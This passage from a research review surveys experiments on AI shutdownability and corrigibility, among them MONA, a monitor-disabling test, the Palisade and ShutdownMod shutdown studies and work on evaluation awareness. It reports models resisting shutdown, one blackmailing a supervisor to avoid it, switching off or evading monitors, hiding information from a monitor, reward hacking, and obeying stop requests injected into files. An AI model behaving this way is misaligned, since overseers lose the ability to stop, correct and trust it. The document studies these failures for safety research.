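None of these experiments gave a quantilizer, or an agent uncertain about its goal, an off-switch it could disable, and it isn't clear that any other experiment has. Cullen and colleagues list only three proposals for shutdownable agents that have experimental support: the learning rules studied by Orseau and Armstrong, Hudson's transformation, and training agents to be indifferent to the length of a run. They include the uncertain robot of the off-switch game among earlier proposals, but not among those with experimental support. Leike and colleagues mentioned uncertainty about the reward as a possible solution to the warehouse problem but didn't test it. The closest simulations are Carey's, in which quantilizers played games with faulty scores, and those of Milli and colleagues, in which robots decided whether to follow orders, but neither gave the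 agent an off-switch to disable.

To test uncertainty fairly, the warehouse test would need informative interruptions and no penalty for the steps a robot spends frozen. Its current interruptions are as uninformative as the lightning strike in the off-switch game, so an uncertain robot would press the button too. Making them informative wouldn't be enough on its own. Suppose the goal is worth −50 in half of all episodes, and the robot freezes in exactly those episodes. The direct route is still worth −29 on average, because a frozen robot loses 1 at every step. Pressing the button is worth 1/2 × 38 + 1/2 × (−62) = −12, so the robot presses it.

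The designers would have to supply a quantilizer with a trusted distribution of routes. If they used recorded human play, they would first have to decide whether to tell the players what the button was for.

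## Tests on language models

Unlike a gridworld agent, a language model can read an instruction to stop and doubt that the instruction is genuine. Some researchers have changed a model's training or its goal and measured whether it then cheats or interferes with its overseers less often. Others have given existing models a task and told them to stop before they finished it.

### Training on one step at a time

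Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, ran the closest thing to a test of myopia in language models. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, through several steps that work only in combination. Training goes as follows:

1. The model takes one step of a task.
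2. An overseer forecasts how useful that step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what follows from it.
3. Training reinforces the step according to its immediate reward plus the forecast.
4. The model takes its next step, and the reward for that step has no effect on how training treats the earlier one.

Ordinary training instead reinforces each step for all the rewards that come after it. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests and easy tests both score 0.9, but the program scores 0.5 on the thorough tests and 1 on the easy ones. The totals are 1.4 and 1.9, so ordinary training favors easy tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step with 0.9 either way, so it gives the model no reason to write easy tests.

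Farquhar and colleagues built a task like this for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward in training but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. The researchers trained each version ten times, with the same scoring at each step.

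In another task, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. Correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than that with almost no penalties. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality, so it had learned to pass on the information without alerting the monitor. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

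The third environment was a gridworld where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera and score twice. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures, reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), come from the original experiment's released results and not from newly trained agents, so they aren't an independent replication.

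### Where the forecasts come from

MONA stops working if the overseer's scores depend on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the result to score the summary. The model being trained went back to passing on nationality, because doing so helped the copy make the rewarded decision.

In the gridworld, Heath tried a more practical source of forecasts, a small model that had learned to predict whether an action would lead to intended behavior or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually fails at its task has few chances to cheat, so this result doesn't show that learned forecasts are safe.

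Farquhar and colleagues describe several limits of MONA. It can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that handles only the tests it can see. It may also reduce performance, because the model won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize in advance. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players, would have been hard to learn this way. MONA also removes only the incentive that training provides, so a model that has acquired a character inclined to cheat may still cheat.

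Nobody asked the model to stop in any of these tasks, so they measure multi-step reward hacking, not acceptance of shutdown. The loan task is relevant to vigilance because overseers who rely on a monitor need models that don't learn to evade it. The theory is less reassuring about the stop button. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's forecast, and the forecast itself can favor sabotage.

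Suppose the forecast for each step is the score a trusted worker would get if they took over afterwards. In the stop-button example, disabling the button still scores 9 and working normally scores 5, so training favors disabling it even if the worker would never do so. As in Shah's defence of approval, the button is safe only if overseers score sabotage lower.

### Describing a different goal

Hudson tested the corrigibility transformation on language models without training them, by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. Three models each received 64 programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, and the prompt told them to cheat. A monitor read their reasoning, and the prompt warned that they would not be able to run their code if it detected an intention to cheat. Hudson told the models that they could switch the monitor off, and measured how often they did:

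| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 73.4% | 1.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B had a lower rate with the original goal partly because it often refused to take part. Attempts to disguise reasoning also fell, from 17.3% to 0.1% on average, and Kimi-K2.5 made almost all of them. The models cheated about equally often with both goals, and the monitor caught nearly every case. The models therefore kept pursuing the original task while leaving the monitor on, which is what the transformation should produce.

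The cause is less clear. The transformed goal included an instruction not to disable the monitor, and Hudson didn't test that instruction by itself, so the models may simply have been following it. The experiment also can't show whether a model trained on such a goal would keep it in new situations.

### Training away preferences about run length

In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the reward that makes an agent choose at random between short and long runs. They trained on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each offering a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. Before training, Qwen chose a long run with probability 0.995 and Llama with probability 0.789. After training, on new kinds of task, the probabilities were 0.487 and 0.502, and both models almost always avoided the bad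 options.

The gridworld experiments hadn't tested whether such a model also refuses to pay for a longer run, as Thornley's theory predicts. Cullen and colleagues tested this with 500 prompts of a kind the models hadn't seen in training. To see how such a prompt works, suppose a model can leave the chance of shutdown alone and score 10 in a short run or 40 in a long one, each with probability 1/2. Or it can make the long run 90% likely, but score 2 less in either case:

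- leaving the chance alone: 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 40 = 25
- influencing it: 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 38 = 35

A maximizer influences the chance of shutdown. A neutral agent doesn't, because it would lose 2 whichever run it got.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

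The training moved Llama's average further from 50% and took Qwen's well past 50%. If it had simply made the models choose more randomly, both averages would have moved towards 50%. In control tests, Qwen influenced shutdown when doing so improved its score for each run length, as a neutral agent should. Llama had become reluctant to influence shutdown even then, so it had learned something broader than neutrality.

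This is the most direct evidence so far that training on one property can produce another that helps keep a model correctable. But the trained models still gave the option of influencing shutdown an average probability of 23% to 30%. In an earlier experiment, where a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to get a longer run, training reduced the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%. The evidence is also limited because the main tests are multiple-choice questions about imagined tasks. The models had no tools, and nobody was trying to stop them.

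### Interrupting models during a task

The best-known observation of shutdown resistance comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization. As Thorstad describes the study, they gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

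Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the models should comply even if shutdown interrupted their task left Grok 4 at 67%. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

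Critics blamed the models' refusal to shut down on poor training incentives and ambiguous instructions, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found support for the explanation that the instructions were ambiguous. Thorstad reports that in their tests of three leading models, resistance disappeared when they explained how the models should shut themselves down. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace them.

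Thorstad doubts that the Palisade study is good evidence about catastrophes because nothing harmful would have happened in the task, the study used only one task, most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and further clarification removed the resistance. These are good reasons not to predict that future systems will resist shutdown when lives are at stake. They do less to weaken the narrower conclusion that three capable models usually kept working when they could have let the script stop them, and that their overseers had to find the right wording to change this. People who need to stop a system in an emergency may not have time to try several instructions.

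### Inserting a stop request

A later study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether resistance extends beyond a single task. It cut off a recording of an AI agent at work, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorized operator. The study tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources, inserting six versions of the request at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in total. Two of the sources, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, are standard sets of programming and command-line tasks, and the third, SWE-chat, contains real conversations between developers and coding assistants.

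They also ran a smaller test on the two standard sets, in which the request arrived as plain text and the model had no way to check it. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model didn't stop:

| | SWE-bench | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
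| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0.0 |

With the signature check, most models stopped almost every time. Failures to stop were far rarer than in the Palisade study, but the tasks and instructions differ too much for the comparison to show that models have become more obedient. The effect of the check itself is also uncertain, because the instructions that came with it named a trusted operator and told the model how to stop.

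The wording of the request also mattered. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to stop in 18.2% of tests when simply ordered to stop, and Kimi failed in 7.4% when the request mentioned an emergency elsewhere. In all three sources, the models failed to stop least often when told that someone had cancelled the task. A warning that the budget was nearly spent, followed by an order to stop at once, sometimes led a model to keep working. Kimi responded to one such message by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

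Some models continued because they doubted the request to stop. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the responses that failed to stop called the request suspicious, although few of those models used the signature check. On SWE-chat, however, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, and the most common explanation was that the task came first. These percentages should be read with caution, because another AI model sorted the explanations, and a model's explanation may not be its actual reason. About 18% of the SWE-chat failures were responses that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

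Models that stop too readily are also a problem. Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorized stop requests in files that the models read during a task, without offering a signature check. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 tests, Grok in 15, Fable in one and Qwen in none. A system that stops for anyone isn't under its overseers' control, so obedience tests need unauthorized requests as well as authorized ones.

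The method matches one part of Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience well, because the request to stop arrives regardless of what the agent did beforehand. But their definition also covers everything the agent has started. ShutdownMod counts it as a success if the agent replies that it will stop, without checking whether any program is still running.

It also can't detect a model that prevents the request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

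### Are these models myopic or mild?

Developers train language models on tasks that end, so the models look myopic. If nothing after the end of a task affects the reward, training gives a model no reason to keep itself running afterwards. The boxed agent BoMAI relies on the same idea. But the Palisade study and ShutdownMod both interrupt a model before it has finished its task. Stopping then forfeits any reward for finishing, so even a model that optimizes only for reward within the task has a reason to continue. Ordinary training also reinforces early steps for rewards later in the task. A model that resists in these tests therefore isn't a counterexample to the limited guarantee for agents with a discount factor of 0.

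Developers use penalties to keep a model close to a reference model. This is a form of mild optimization, but how much it restrains the model depends on the penalty's weight, β. Suppose the reference model ignores 1% of stop requests, and finishing a task earns 1 more unit of reward than stopping. With β = 1, the best policy ignores about 2.7% of requests, and with β = 0.2, about 60%. Farquhar and colleagues write that distance from the reference model doesn't measure danger, and that the right weight is hard to choose when overseers can't detect the behavior they want to prevent.

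Tests like these can show that a model isn't correctable, but not that it has a myopic goal or chooses mildly among its options. A model may also keep working because it was told both to finish the task and to stop, and misjudged which instruction had priority. A model that resists is therefore at most a weak counterexample to the claim that these properties keep a system correctable. It is better evidence against the practical assumption that training on limited tasks with a divergence penalty will make a model stop when told to. Models that obey are equally weak evidence for the claim, since they may stop only because their developers trained them to follow instructions.

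Uncertainty about what people want is no easier to identify. Most models in ShutdownMod stopped more often when they could confirm who had sent the request. One would expect this of an agent that defers only to reliable signals, but a model with a fixed goal of obeying its operator would do the same.

### Models that suspect a test

All these results apply to ordinary use only if models behave there as they do in tests. Hudson told the models in the prompt that they were taking part in AI safety research. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models how likely each transcript was to come from a test. When the transcripts included the stop request, the average score was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use scored 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked no more artificial to the two models than real conversations did.

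The judges weren't the models under test, though, and those models may have noticed things the judges missed. Biyani and colleagues are concerned that models recognize tests and change their behavior, citing earlier research that includes *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025) by Joe Needham and colleagues.

Such suspicion could bias the results in either direction. A model might obey because it expects researchers to be watching, or ignore a stop request because it believes nothing real is at stake. Obedience is harder to interpret, because a model that stopped on request only when it suspected a test could pass every test it recognized and still ignore its overseers in ordinary use. Agents showed a similar pattern in one of the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, where they learned to avoid a forbidden shortcut only while a supervisor was present.
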